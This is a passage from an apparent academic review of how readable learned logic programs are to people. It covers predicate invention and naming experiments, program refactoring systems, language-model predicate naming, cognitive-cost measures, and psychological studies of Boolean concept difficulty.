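Fürnkranz and colleagues argue that the structured version is much easier to understand because it has fewer rules and builds the concept from smaller ones, though they know of no psychological work that supports this. The advantage is not obvious, since each flat rule makes sense by itself, whereas a reader of the structured version has to carry a result through four steps and sometimes reverse it. How easy the structured version is to understand also depends heavily on its names. A reader can tell from the name "parity345" what the predicate means and which attributes it covers, but could not from a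 label such as p2. Anyone who recognises the concept can ignore both versions and count the true attributes.

### Public and private names

A predicate counts as an invention depending on what the learner knew beforehand, and as public or private depending on what its readers know. For a learner that knows only father and mother, "parent" is an invention. It is public to almost everyone under that name, but private under the name p1. A learner may also start with predicates that its readers have never heard of, such as "phenanthrene", which is public among chemists but private among most other people.

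### The Osnabrück experiment

In April 2016 Schmid and colleagues tested the effects of helpers and names on cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück who had all taken at least one Prolog course. Three of the 87 students who started did not finish. The researchers excluded another six for answering "don't know" to more than half of the questions, which left 78.

After a practice problem about siblings, the students worked through the four family programs in the order grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent, ancestor. The target predicate always had the name p. The researchers varied three things:

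- **Names.** The public version used father and mother, with ordinary first names in the family tree. The private version used q1 and q2, with two-letter codes for the people.
- **Helper.** A program either included the helper p1, meaning "parent", or did without it. Each student saw the helper in two of the four programs.
- **Naming.** Students had to suggest a meaningful name for p, and for p1 if it was there, either before or after answering the questions about the program.

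This 2×2×2 design produced eight groups of about ten students. Students answered seven questions about each program. Five were about whether p held for a particular pair, such as p(bill,bob), and two were about who could replace X in a query such as p(john,X). The score was the number of correct answers.

Average scores were higher with public names on all four programs. The difference was statistically significant only for grandfather, at an estimated 1.55 questions (p = 0.03). For great-grandparent it was 1.12 questions (p = 0.069). Three factors and four programs make at least twelve tests. Even if no factor had any effect, twelve independent tests would have a 46 per cent chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05, so the consistent direction is better evidence for public names than the one significant result.

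The grandfather program with the helper is printed with its two conditions swapped. If the students saw it that way, p included a father's mother, so "grandfather" was not a correct name for it. That could help explain why 46 of them gave a wrong name, more than for any other program. It might also explain why the effect of public names on this program depended on whether the helper was present (p = 0.017). The private version also replaced the people's names with codes, so the experiment cannot show how much of any benefit came from the predicate names.

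The helper brought no general benefit. It was most likely to help with great-grandparent, where it removes three quarters of the text. Even there, Schmid and colleagues report a benefit only for students who had private names and did the naming afterwards. Among these students, those with the helper scored about 1.6 questions higher than those without it (p = 0.09), with roughly ten students in each group. Schmid and colleagues count this as partial confirmation that invention helps when it makes a program smaller. They point out that these students had the hardest task, with neither familiar names nor a prompt to think about the meaning. The explanation is reasonable, but the result is weak evidence for it.

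Asking students to name the predicates first did not help in general either, which surprised the researchers. In a pilot study with 16 computer science students at Imperial College London, some participants had written names on their papers without being asked before answering the questions, apparently because this made the questions easier. However, in Osnabrück, students who found a correct name scored higher. The table gives average scores out of seven, with the number of students in brackets.

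| Program | Correct name | Wrong name | No name | All students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 6.68 (28) | 5.15 (46) | 4.75 (4) | 5.7 |
| Grandparent | 6.56 (50) | 5.04 (23) | 3.40 (5) | 5.9 |
| Great-grandparent | 6.76 (54) | 5.78 (18) | 3.00 (6) | 6.2 |
| Ancestor | 5.75 (32) | 3.08 (39) | 2.86 (7) | 4.2 |

For every program, students who named it correctly did significantly better on questions about it than students who named it wrongly (p < 0.001). This does not show that the name helped, because students who understand a program can both name it and answer questions about it. The instruction to name the program first is a better test, because the researchers controlled who received it, and it made no general difference. But many of these students came up with a bad name, so the result does not show whether readers benefit from being given a good one. Typical wrong names were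 too narrow, such as "grandson" for grandparent, or too broad, such as "related" for ancestor.

### Order, size and memory

The ancestor program had the lowest scores and the great-grandparent program had the highest. This is the opposite of what we would expect from size alone, since without the helper ancestor has only 10 literals and great-grandparent has 32.

Every student saw the programs in the same order. Practice could explain why scores rose over the first three, and students may have been tired or bored by the time they reached ancestor, the last. The sudden drop of two questions after a steady rise looks more like an effect of recursion than of tiredness, but only testing a different order could settle it. Schmid and colleagues planned such a follow-up. Oddly, they also found that the highest scores on ancestor came from students with private names and no helper, a condition that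 should have been among the hardest.

The experiment was also a poor test of size. With the helper, all four programs are about equally long, and only great-grandparent differs greatly in size between its two versions. Students averaged 6.2 out of 7 on great-grandparent, which left little room for improvement. There was even less room at Imperial, where 13 of the 16 students in the pilot answered everything correctly.

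The most serious gap is that the experiment did not test memory. The researchers' own definition of comprehensibility requires people to answer "without further sight" of the program, but the page after the first reading showed the family tree, the facts and the program again alongside a question. A helper therefore could not improve scores by being easier to remember, which is one of the main reasons to expect chunks to help. A student who had recognised p as "great-grandparent" could also answer from the tree without looking at the clauses again. The scores thus measure how well people use a program they can see, on concepts they already know.

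Answer times do little to fill these gaps. Students who answered faster tended to score higher (r = −0.38), but the recorded time ran until the last of the seven answers, so it included more than the time spent studying the program. Fürnkranz and colleagues observe that public names did not consistently shorten answer times, although one would expect a structured program to be easier when its parts mean something to the reader. They also call for further work on whether compression is what matters.

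Students who named a predicate correctly usually answered faster, except for *ancestor*. Schmid and colleagues therefore suggest that a system could treat a long hesitation as a sign of trouble and show the reader examples of the predicate, such as pairs of ancestors and descendants highlighted in the tree.

### Restructuring whole programs

Some systems take a finished program and look for helpers that would shorten it. Dumančić, Guns and Cropper (2020), in *Knowledge Refactoring for Inductive Program Synthesis*, called this task knowledge refactoring and built a system, Knorf, to do it. They wanted to improve learning by letting the learner reuse the helpers in later tasks. In tests on building Lego structures and transforming text, learning from refactored knowledge raised accuracy as much as fourfold and halved learning times.

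Knorf considers only groups of conditions that already occur together in some rule. Liu and colleagues drop this restriction in their system MaxRefactor and prove that helpers with no repeated variables in their bodies are always enough to reach the smallest size. To show what this allows, they add two rules to the program about g, for a total of 30 literals, and then introduce a helper with seven arguments:

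```
aux3(A,B,C,D,E,F,G) :- p(A), p(B), q(C,D), q(E,F), r(G).
g(A) :- aux3(A,A,A,B,A,B,B), s(A,B).
```

The second line replaces the first rule of the original program. With the other five rules rewritten in the same way, the program has 22 literals, but its Sz rises from 71 to 92, and the largest number of variables in a clause rises from three to seven. To understand the new rule, a reader has to match seven arguments to their places, write out p(A), p(A), q(A,B), q(A,B) and r(B), and remove the repetitions, whereas the original rule stated these conditions directly. A learner that minimises literals will still choose the new version.

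MaxRefactor works well by its own standard, with a compression rate 30 to 60 per cent higher than Knorf's on 196 text-processing programs. Finding the smallest refactoring is NP-hard, though, and removing the last few literals can take a long time. For one program about drug interactions, MaxRefactor found a version with 630 literals within five minutes, then needed more than 40 hours to prove that the minimum was 623, a difference no reader would notice.

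In 2024 Hocquette, Dumančić and Cropper, in *Learning Logic Programs by Discovering Higher-Order Abstractions*, went a step further with a system called Stevie. It looks for programs with the same shape and turns the part that differs into a variable. One of their programs changes every letter in a list to a capital, and another adds one to every number in a list. Each has 10 literals, most of which just move through the list one element at a time. Stevie writes that part once, in a form equivalent to this:

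```
ho(A,B,P) :- empty(A), empty(B).
ho(A,B,P) :- head(A,H), tail(A,T), P(H,I),
             head(B,I), tail(B,U), ho(T,U,P).
capitals(A,B) :- ho(A,B,uppercase).
add_one(A,B) :- ho(A,B,increment).
```

Here P stands for a predicate instead of an individual, so ho is a higher-order predicate. The head of a list is its first element, and the tail is the rest. The two programs now have 14 literals in total, down from 20. Programmers call ho "map". Stevie also generated "filter", which keeps the elements that pass a test, and "fold", which combines a list into one value, such as its largest element. In the experiments, these abstractions raised the accuracy of an ILP system on new tasks by up to 27 per cent and cut its learning time by up to 47 per cent. Some also helped in other domains, such as chess problems and drawing lines.

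Compression alone led Stevie astray. Left to minimise size, it often chose abstractions such as this one:

```
ho(A,B,P,Q,R) :- P(A,C), Q(C,D), R(D,B).
```

This describes a chain of any three relations. The great-grandparent clause becomes ho(A,B,parent,parent,parent), which is shorter but no clearer. Hocquette and colleagues therefore added a penalty for each higher-order variable, which raised accuracy by up to 8 per cent and reduced learning time by up to 37 per cent. They conclude that compression is not the best measure for finding useful abstractions. Compression can also miss useful abstractions, as when Stevie never found one needed to learn about palindromes because that abstraction did not make the earlier programs shorter.

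These gains all benefit the learner. Someone who knows "map" can read map(A,B,uppercase) at a glance, but Stevie's own output contains only labels. Hocquette and colleagues renamed the abstractions in their figures for clarity, so those versions look readable partly because a person chose the names. Neither they nor Liu and colleagues tested their restructured programs on readers. Outside ILP, *Leroy* (2024), which extracts reusable functions from Python code, also reports results only for compression and lists readability among the qualities "yet to be tested".

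### Names from language models

Language models can supply names for invented predicates. King expects them to make predicate invention much more practical by proposing names and definitions that mean something to a scientist, but regards this as a research programme, not yet a finished result. A proposed name may not match its definition, or may match it and still not help.

In *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models*, Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) studied the first kind of failure. They took rule sets with known names, replaced some of the names with placeholders, and asked seven language models to fill them in. Each model made three suggestions and then chose one. Four of the models and 14 people graded the proposals, giving 1 for a correct and precise name, 0.5 for a correct but overly general one, and 0 for a wrong one.

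In the one-clause grandparent program, six of the seven models correctly named the helper "parent". In a set of arithmetic rules, only one model came up with "divisor". Several others proposed "divisible" or a similar name, which reverses the relation: 3 is a divisor of 12 but is not divisible by 12. The model judges also picked the reversed name, while the people picked the correct one. For a predicate that multiplies two numbers, the model judges scored "findLeastCommonMultipleIntermediate" highest, ahead of "multiply", although the longer name describes where the predicate occurs in the program rather than what it does.

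People also made mistakes. Eight of the 14 gave at least partial credit to "ancestor" as a name for "parent". The name sounds acceptable because every parent is an ancestor, but it would turn the grandparent clause into "an ancestor of an ancestor", which includes great-grandparents.

The seven models are now out of date, and several were small even then, so their error rates are a poor guide to what current models can do. The examples were also easy, mostly family relations and arithmetic that the models had probably seen in training. When Gentili and colleagues tried 24 predicates from a real data set about molecules that cause mutations, they judged the method unsuccessful and concluded that an expert would have to assess the names. One model, for example, proposed "fused_aromatic_tricycles_non_overlapping" for "anthracene". Almost all the names in that program were missing, which left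 the models little context.

A newer system has the language model invent the predicate as well as name it. In *ADVENT*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) disguised nine poker hands as trains so that the models would not recognise them. A model is given a few examples and proposes a named predicate with a Prolog definition. Prolog runs the definition on positive and negative examples and returns the results, and the model can revise its proposal up to three times. Aleph then learns a rule using the new predicate. A trial counted as a success only if Aleph learned the correct rule.

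| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Aleph alone | 0% |
| Invention by a language model, no check | 58% |
| The model criticises its own proposals | 73% |
| Prolog checks the proposals | 80% |

Aleph's result of zero exaggerates the contrast with ILP, since Aleph cannot invent predicates and Yu and colleagues did not test an ILP system that can. Aleph also learned six of the nine concepts when each card had a fixed position. But the comparison among the other three methods shows that running the definitions is worthwhile.

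The check does not cover the name. Prolog would run a predicate called same_color in the same way if its definition compared shapes. A wrong name could mislead the system as well as its readers, because ADVENT stores the predicates it invents and the model later uses their names and definitions to decide which ones to reuse. Without this store, the success rate fell from 80 to 67 per cent. Names also strongly influenced what the models recognised. They never recognised the poker hands disguised as trains, but they did so immediately when the researchers replaced the names for suit and rank with neutral labels such as X₁.

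Yu and colleagues describe their rules as interpretable by people but did not test this with people. Gentili and colleagues had people grade names but did not have them use the names. In the trial by Ai and colleagues, machine-written explanations did not improve people's performance. These explanations included intuitive names that language models had invented for the learned predicates, but the names were only one part of the explanations, so the trial cannot show whether they helped.

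A simple experiment could test how the choice of names affects understanding. Three groups would study different versions of the same program, with names from a language model, names from an expert, or labels such as p1, and then classify new cases. Researchers could also test a name by itself before running a full trial. They would show readers only the name and a list of pairs, ask them to mark the pairs they think it applies to, and compare their answers with the definition's output. "Ancestor" would fail this test if a reader applied it to a grandmother, whom the definition excludes.

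## Estimating the mental work of applying a rule

Good names tell readers what the parts of a rule mean, but readers still have to carry the rule out, and even a short rule can take a long time. Muggleton (2024), in *Induction of Efficient Programs*, gives the example of permutation sort, which rearranges a list until the result is in order:

```
sort(A,B) :- permute(A,B), sorted(B).
```

If the background knowledge contains permute and sorted, a program that sorts a list by trying its permutations has three literals, as many as a grandparent clause with two parent conditions. But ten playing cards have 3,628,800 possible orders, and someone who tried one per second could need 42 days to sort them. Merge sort, which splits the cards into two halves, sorts each half and merges the results, is a longer program, but it sorts ten cards with at most 25 comparisons.

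The amount of work also depends on the query. The two programs for finding duplicates in a list that Cropper and Dumančić compare show this. The names duplicate and adjacent below stand for the labels f and f1 in the original programs. Metagol learned the first, which compares each item with all the items after it:

```
duplicate(L,X) :- head(L,X), tail(L,R), element(R,X).
duplicate(L,X) :- tail(L,R), duplicate(R,X).
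```

A system called Metaopt learned the second, which sorts the list first so that equal items end up next to each other:

```
duplicate(L,X) :- mergesort(L,S), adjacent(S,X).
adjacent(L,X)  :- head(L,X), tail(L,R), head(R,X).
adjacent(L,X)  :- tail(L,R), adjacent(R,X).
```

The first program has seven literals and the second has ten. Given the letters of "program", the shorter one finds the repeated r after nine comparisons, while the longer one may need 20, most of them for sorting. On a list of 1,000 items, the shorter program may need 499,500 comparisons and the longer one fewer than 10,000. The shorter program is better for someone who only checks short words. A measure of the work needed to run a program therefore has to specify the queries, while a measure of text size doesn't have to.

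The early limit of 7 ± 2 clauses per definition, used in the chess endgame program and based on Miller's work on short-term memory, does not measure how much work it takes to run a program. Permutation sort easily meets the limit, although it is very slow. The limit also applies to each definition separately, so a program can have hundreds of definitions and still comply. Someone with the rules on paper has to remember the intermediate results but not the clauses.

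### Learning programs that are cheap to run

Cropper and Muggleton (2015), in *Learning Efficient Logical Robot Strategies Involving Composable Objects*, built Metagol_O, a version of Metagol that minimises the work a program does when run as well as the length of its text. One task is to teach a robot postman to collect and deliver letters along a road. Each step along the road counts as 1 unit of work, as does each pick-up or delivery.

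Metagol learned a strategy that carries one letter at a time, while Metagol_O learned one that first collects all the letters in a postbag. Both strategies have five clauses of three literals each, so counting clauses or literals cannot distinguish them. In one example, the robot starts at place 0 and has to take one letter from place 1 to place 5 and another from place 3 to place 1. This takes 24 units of work without the bag and 16 with it. For n letters and d places, the best strategy without a bag takes at most n(2d + 2) units, and the best one with a bag takes at most 2(n + d). With ten letters and 50 places, these limits are 1,020 and 120.

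Metagol_O first finds a program with as few clauses as possible and adds up the resources it uses when run on the examples. It then looks for the smallest program that uses fewer resources, and repeats this until no such program exists. Metaopt uses the same procedure but counts the inference steps that Prolog takes, including those that lead to dead ends. In the task about repeated items, Metaopt can therefore start with the two-clause program and move on to the longer one.

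These measures describe a machine's work. Prolog can easily store a sorted list of 1,000 items, but a person sorting ten cards mentally may forget the first few before reaching the last. An estimate of mental work should count both the number of steps and how much information each step involves.

### Cognitive cost

In their 2021 study of explanations, Ai and colleagues proposed such an estimate, which they call cognitive cost. They start by assigning a cost C to each expression:

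- A variable costs 1.
- A constant costs as many units as it has characters.
- The final result, true or false, costs 1.
- An atom (a predicate applied to its arguments) costs 1 plus the costs of its arguments.

The execution stack S(P,q) consists of the expressions that program P evaluates in order to answer query q. The cognitive cost of the program on that query is the sum

Cog(P,q) = Σ C(t), over all t in S(P,q)

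Their worked example comes from noughts and crosses. The expression b(x,x,o,e,x,e,o,e,o) describes a board row by row, with e for an empty square. It costs 10, which is 1 for b and 1 for each square. The query asks for a position S that a player can reach from this board in one move:

| Expression on the stack | Cost |
|---|---|
| move(old board, S) | 12 |
| move(old board, new board) | 21 |
| True | 1 |
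| Total | 34 |

The first line scores 1 for move, 10 for the board and 1 for the variable S. In the second line, a new board with an extra x in the bottom middle square replaces S, so the line scores 1 + 10 + 10. This move happens to win the game by completing the middle column, but the 34 units measure only the work of finding a legal move, not of noticing the win.

In a later study of merge sort, Ai and colleagues also limited the length of the stack, so that the sum is always finite.

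Unlike Sz, cognitive cost varies with the query, and it rises when a program has to try many possibilities. But some of its values are odd. The query grandparent(ann,bob) has a value of 7 and grandparent(steve,spongebob) has a value of 15, although the second is no harder to think about. A predicate symbol adds 1 whether or not the reader knows what it means.

A more serious problem is that the measure does not count the work inside a background predicate. Suppose a predicate counts a player's pairs, where a pair is two marks in a line whose third square is empty. To apply it, a person may have to inspect all eight lines on the board. The predicate scores 13, almost all of which comes from writing down the board. The measure would also fail to capture the problem with the driving directions in the xkcd comic. If prime_highway is a background predicate, checking whether highway 8051 is prime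 scores 5 for the query itself, but few drivers would notice that 8,051 is 83 × 97.

### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues argue that a learned rule can help people only if it is simple enough to learn and easy enough to apply. They call the range where a rule meets both conditions the "cognitive window" and define it in two conjectures.

The first conjecture is about learning. It assumes that people learn a rule by searching through possible rules and eliminating those that do not fit, and that they can search only so many. Suppose a program has n clauses, each of which follows one of m templates and has at most j conditions. There are p predicates to choose from. Each clause then allows up to m choices of template and p choices for each of its 1 + j predicates. The number of possible programs is therefore

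B = mⁿ pⁿ⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾

According to the conjecture, each group of people H has a maximum number of clauses, n, that everyone in the group can comprehend. The value of B for that n is the group's cognitive bound, B(P,H). In the experiment, m was 4 and both p and j were 2, so each clause multiplies the number of programs by 32. Four clauses allow 1,048,576 programs, and seven allow about 34 billion.

The second conjecture links this bound, and cognitive cost, to the explanatory effect E_ex, which is people's accuracy after an explanation minus their accuracy after studying examples alone. It has two parts:

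1. If the learned program belongs to a space of more than B(P,H) programs, then E_ex < 0.
2. If the learned program costs at least as much to run as a basic solution, on the queries that people have to answer, then E_ex ≤ 0.

The basic solution is a program that uses as few background predicates as possible. It represents what people would do without help, although another available program may take less mental work to apply.

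Both parts of the conjecture describe when an explanation will fail, and neither guarantees that a rule inside the window will help. In 2025 Ai and colleagues summarised the earlier findings more strongly, writing that explanations become counterproductive when their informational content exceeds the mental work of solving the problem unaided. The second part of the conjecture predicts only that such explanations don't help.

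If m, p and j are the same on both sides, the first part only compares numbers of clauses. Comparing 34 billion programs with a million, for example, means comparing seven clauses with four. So for a given task the bound is a limit on the number of clauses, like the limit in the chess program, except that its value can differ between groups of people.

### The Island Game

To test the window, Ai and colleagues used three strategies for noughts and crosses, which a learner called MIPlain had found for the player who starts, x. They are ways to win in one, two and three moves. With most of MIPlain's helper predicates merged into the main clauses, they are:

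```
win_1(A,B) :- move(A,B), won(B).
win_2(A,B) :- move(A,B), number_of_pairs(B,x,2),
              number_of_pairs(B,o,0).
win_3(A,B) :- move(A,B), number_of_pairs(B,x,1),
              move(B,C), number_of_pairs(C,x,0), win_2(C,D).
```

A player can win in two moves by creating two pairs while the opponent has none, because the opponent can block only one of them. To win in three moves, the player first creates one pair, which the opponent has to block, and then uses the two-move strategy.

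The basic solution came from MIGO, an earlier learner that was given only which moves are legal and which positions are won. To find a win in two moves, MIGO's program has to look ahead at the opponent's replies, whereas MIPlain's program counts pairs on the board. MIPlain's strategies have a lower cognitive cost than MIGO's for wins in two and three moves, but not for wins in one move, where the two programs are effectively the same.

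The participants played the Island Game, the disguised version of noughts and crosses. It has three islands with three territories each, and every territory has one or more resources. A player wins by taking a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The nine territories correspond to the nine squares and the ways of winning to the eight lines, but the layout hides this.

All participants first learned the rules and took a test of 15 questions, five for each kind of win, in which they chose the best move. During training they learned what a pair is, chose between two moves in each of nine positions, and were then told which move was right. The explanation group also received comments generated from MIPlain's rules, for example that a move gave them two pairs and left the opponent with none. A final test used rotated and flipped versions of the original positions.

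The main sample came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Of 90 people, Ai and colleagues analysed the 58 whose initial scores were within one standard deviation of the mean, with 29 in each group.

| Strategy | MIPlain's clauses | Cheaper than the basic solution? | Result with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | 1 | No | No benefit |
| Win in two moves | 2 | Yes | Better (p = 0.028) |
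| Win in three moves | 7, including 2 for the two-move win | Yes | Worse (p = 0.005) |

The results fit the pattern the window predicts. The harm is the more striking result because the explanations were entirely correct. Ai and colleagues suggest that people had learned only part of the three-move strategy. A player who remembers to create one pair, but not what has to follow, may well do worse than one who works out each position afresh.

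The evidence for the window is weaker than it looks in the table, because the limit on clauses came from the same experiment. Ai and colleagues asked some participants to describe their strategies in writing and counted how many of the conditions about pairs they mentioned. The three-move strategy has four such conditions. Few people in the online sample mentioned more than one, and few in a small sample of students mentioned more than two. The researchers took this to mean that the groups could handle two and four clauses respectively, and used these limits to explain why the seven-clause strategy did harm. A proper test would fix the limit first and then predict the results for new rules or new people.

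People may also understand more than they can write down. The number of clauses depends on how a program is divided. If we merge all the helpers, including win_2, the three-move strategy becomes a single clause with seven conditions. It then meets any limit on the number of clauses, although it is no easier to learn.

Three earlier trials used ordinary noughts and crosses, with undergraduates at Imperial College London, pupils at a German middle school and another online sample. None showed a consistent effect. Ai and colleagues reasonably suggest that the adults already played well and that the pupils had too much information to take in. But the strategies and their cognitive costs are the same in both versions of the game, so the window alone cannot explain the difference. Any prediction must also take into account what people already know.

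The student sample for the Island Game had thirteen participants, too few to settle the matter. Selection by initial score left seven in the explanation group and two in the other. Their results varied widely and showed no significant effect.

In the online sample, both groups were selected by initial score in the same way, so the selection is unlikely to have caused the difference between them. However, the results apply only to people with middling initial scores. Because there are three kinds of win to test, a cautious analysis would require a p-value below about 0.017, and only the harm meets that threshold. The paper describes the harm as a drop in the group's performance after the explanations, but the explanatory effect is a comparison with the other group.

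The one-move result supports the second part of the conjecture only in that the study found no benefit, and with 29 people per group it could easily have missed a small one. Three strategies from one game also can't separate cognitive cost from simpler measures. The three-move strategy has the most literals and requires the most planning, so counting literals would have predicted the harm too.

### Counting operations in other models

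In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) ran a larger experiment, using models other than logic programs. They measured the work of running a model by counting the arithmetic and yes-or-no operations that a computer performs on a given input. This count can vary between inputs even though the model's size stays the same. In one of their decision trees, an input that passes five branch points takes 17 operations, and one that passes ten takes 32.

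They asked 1,000 people to work by hand through a decision tree, a logistic regression (which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability) and a small neural network. Participants first worked out each model's answer for one input, then judged what it would be for a slightly different input. The analysis covers the 930 people who passed an attention check and said they had tried their best. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

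| Model | Correct on the first input | Correct on the changed input |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% |

People took longer when there were more operations, and some needed over half an hour for the neural network. Only decision trees showed a clear drop in accuracy as the number of operations rose. The other two models showed no clear trend, perhaps because their operation counts varied less or because some participants had not understood the task.

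The result for trees is the most relevant to logical rules, since each path through a tree is a rule. But these participants had the model in front of them and could use a calculator, so the experiment provides little evidence about the burden on memory that cognitive cost is meant to measure.

### How hard it is to answer questions about a model

People who use a rule set may also want to know why it produced a result and what would have changed that result. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) compare kinds of model by how hard it is for a computer to answer such questions. They study three main questions about models whose features and outputs are all yes-or-no values.

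The rule "a person is happy if they are a Lego builder and enjoy Lego" can illustrate all three. For someone who is not a builder and does not enjoy Lego, the rule's answer is no.

- **What is the smallest change that would reverse the answer?** Here it is two changes, because both conditions have to become true.
- **What is the smallest set of features that guarantees the answer?** One is enough, since nobody who is not a builder can satisfy the rule. Barceló and colleagues call such a set a sufficient reason.
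- **If we fix some of the features, how many ways of filling in the rest give a yes?** If we know only that someone is a builder, there are two possibilities, and one of them gives a yes.

For a given question, one class of models is "more c-interpretable" than another if the question belongs to an easier complexity class for the first than for the second. The main results compare decision diagrams (a generalisation of decision trees in which branches can rejoin), perceptrons (which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold) and neural networks with several layers:

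| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Number of completions | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Polynomial time means that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, which usually makes a problem manageable. The other three classes contain problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Researchers believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones. #P is a class of counting problems.

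For a decision tree, the smallest change that flips the answer is easy to find. One compares the case with each path that leads to the other answer, counts the features that differ, and takes the lowest count. For a perceptron, one changes features until the answer flips, starting with those that most strongly support the current answer. Sufficient reasons are harder to find for trees because a reason may have to rule out many paths at once.

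These results match the common opinion that neural networks are harder to interpret than trees, but they do not show whether trees are easier than perceptrons, because each is easier on one question. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) proves that small reasons can be hard to find in a tree even when they only need to make the answer probable. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extends the approach from single answers to a model's overall behaviour.

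For flat rules the most relevant results come from Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*. They show that finding the smallest change, which is easy for decision trees, is hard for both rule sets and rule lists. A small example shows why. Suppose the answer is yes if any of these rules applies:

1. a and b
2. b and c
3. c and d

If all four features are true, all three rules apply, and the answer changes to no only if all of them stop applying. No single change does this, but making b and c false does. In general, the task is to find the fewest features that can be changed to stop every rule from applying. This is the hitting set problem, which is closely related to the set cover problem that learners face when they choose clauses.

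Finding a change that works is difficult even when a small one is known to be enough. With 1,000 features, there are 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples to try, and Ordyniak and colleagues' proof makes it unlikely that any general method avoids this kind of growth in the search.

The criterion has serious limits as a guide to human effort, and Barceló and colleagues do not claim that it is the right definition of interpretability. It describes how hard the worst case becomes as models grow, whereas people usually read small models. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete for decision trees in general, but anyone can do it for a tree with three branch points. A perceptron with 1,000 weights counts as easy, although nobody could add up the weights mentally.

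The criterion also does not reflect the differences that experiments have found. A computer can run all three models in the study by Slack and colleagues in polynomial time, yet people made far fewer mistakes with the trees. Finding the smallest change is hard for both rule sets and rule lists, but participants in the study by Lakkaraju and colleagues did better with sets. In practice, software would look for the smallest change and show the reader the result. The criterion is therefore more useful for predicting whether a tool can answer such questions quickly than whether a person will understand the answer.

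It also applies only to models with a fixed list of yes-or-no features, which excludes most of what ILP systems learn. Applying it to the grandparent clause would require a separate feature for each pair of people who might be parent and child, or about a million features for a family tree of 1,000 people.

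## Checking size against the concepts people find hard

In the early 1960s, decades before ILP researchers ran their own trials, psychologists began asking whether people find longer rules harder. In most of the psychologists' experiments, people learn a category from examples, whereas the user of an ILP system only has to read a rule the system has already found. A category with a short formula could be easy to learn from examples but hard to understand from the formula, so these experiments do not settle whether shorter rules are easier to understand when read.

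### Six ways to divide eight objects

In 1961 Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins studied categories based on three features with two values each. Suppose that objects are black or white, square or triangular, and large or small. That makes eight objects, and each category contains four of them. Many such categories differ only in which feature plays which part. "All the black objects" and "all the squares", for example, have the same structure. Six structures are possible, and these are the shortest formulas for one example of each:

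```
I    black
II   (black and square) or (not black and not square)
III  (black and large) or (square and not large)
IV   (black and (square or large)) or (square and large)
V    (black and (square or large))
     or (not black and not square and not large)
VI   (black and ((square and large) or (not square and not large)))
     or (not black and ((square and not large) or (not square and large)))
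```

Type II consists of the black squares and the white triangles. An object belongs to Type IV if at least two of the words "black", "square" and "large" apply to it. It belongs to Type VI if an odd number of them do, which makes Type VI a small version of the parity problem.

Shepard and colleagues showed some participants one object at a time and had them guess whether it belonged to a category, until they had learned the category. Other participants saw all the objects at once, already divided, and had to remember the division and state a rule for it. The order of difficulty was much the same for both tasks. Type I was the easiest, then Type II, then Types III, IV and V, which were about equally hard, and then Type VI. Later researchers have replicated this order many times, according to Goodwin and Johnson-Laird's review *The acquisition of Boolean concepts* (2013).

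### Boolean complexity

Feldman's *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000) gave a simple explanation of the order, based on Boolean complexity. The Boolean complexity of a category is the number of literals in the shortest formula for it that uses only "and", "or" and "not". A literal is a feature or its negation, and the formula has no head to count. The measure resembles Kolmogorov complexity, but its language is so limited that an exhaustive search will always find the shortest formula.

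Feldman started from a formula that lists every member in full, which takes 4 × 3 = 12 literals for each of the six types. He then shortened it by factoring, as in algebra. For example, "(black and square) or (black and not square)" becomes "black and (square or not square)", which is "black". An exhaustive search for the shortest formula soon takes too long, so Feldman used approximate methods. The shortened formulas for the six types had 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10 literals, which matches the order of difficulty that Shepard and colleagues had found.

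He then tested 41 types of category, with three or four features and two to four members. All but the original six came in two versions, one with the smaller group of objects labelled "examples" and one with the larger group labelled that way, which made 76 concepts in total. The 215 participants saw drawings of amoebas whose nuclei varied in shape, size, shading and number. They viewed all the examples and non-examples on a screen for 10 to 20 seconds, then sorted the same amoebas from memory.

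Accuracy fell as complexity rose, and people did better when the smaller group carried the label. Together, the two factors explained 50 per cent of the variance. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird attributed almost 20 per cent to the labelling, which leaves about 30 per cent for the length of the formula. Feldman called difficulty "directly proportional" to Boolean complexity, which is too strong because complexity leaves most of the variance unexplained. He acknowledged that other factors must be involved. The experiment also tested only memory for objects that people had just seen, whereas in the reading test for comprehensibility people classify new cases.

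The effect of labelling may explain why people learn "black and square" more easily than "black or square", one of the oldest findings in the field. Both formulas have two literals, but if objects come in two colours and two shapes, the first describes one object out of four and the second describes three. The first may therefore be easier because it describes fewer objects, not because it uses "and". If so, an ILP system that could describe either a machine's failures or its successes might help users by describing whichever is rarer.

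### Shorter formulas, worse predictions

The exact match for the six types disappeared when Vigo (2006), in *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, applied a better method of simplification and found shorter formulas for some of them. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird give the corrected counts for Types I to VI as 1, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 10, which no longer predict the order of difficulty. Types II and III tie, although people find Type II easier, and Types III, IV and V differ, although people find them about equally hard.

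For Type III, Feldman's method gives this formula with six literals, two more than necessary:

```
(black and (square or large)) or (not black and square and not large)
```

The longer formula may be closer to how people think. In the examples above, Types III, IV and V each contain three of the four black objects and one white one. Someone could learn any of them as "the black ones, except the small triangle, plus one white one", remembering only which white object to add. Feldman's formulas for all three types follow this pattern, which could be why they matched the data.

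Experiments that Lafond and colleagues published in 2007 fit this explanation. Their participants often used rules that were not minimal. RULEX, a model in which people try simple rules first and then learn the exceptions, could account for these rules. The researchers also rechecked Feldman's 2003 catalogue of 253 category types and revised the complexity values of 148.

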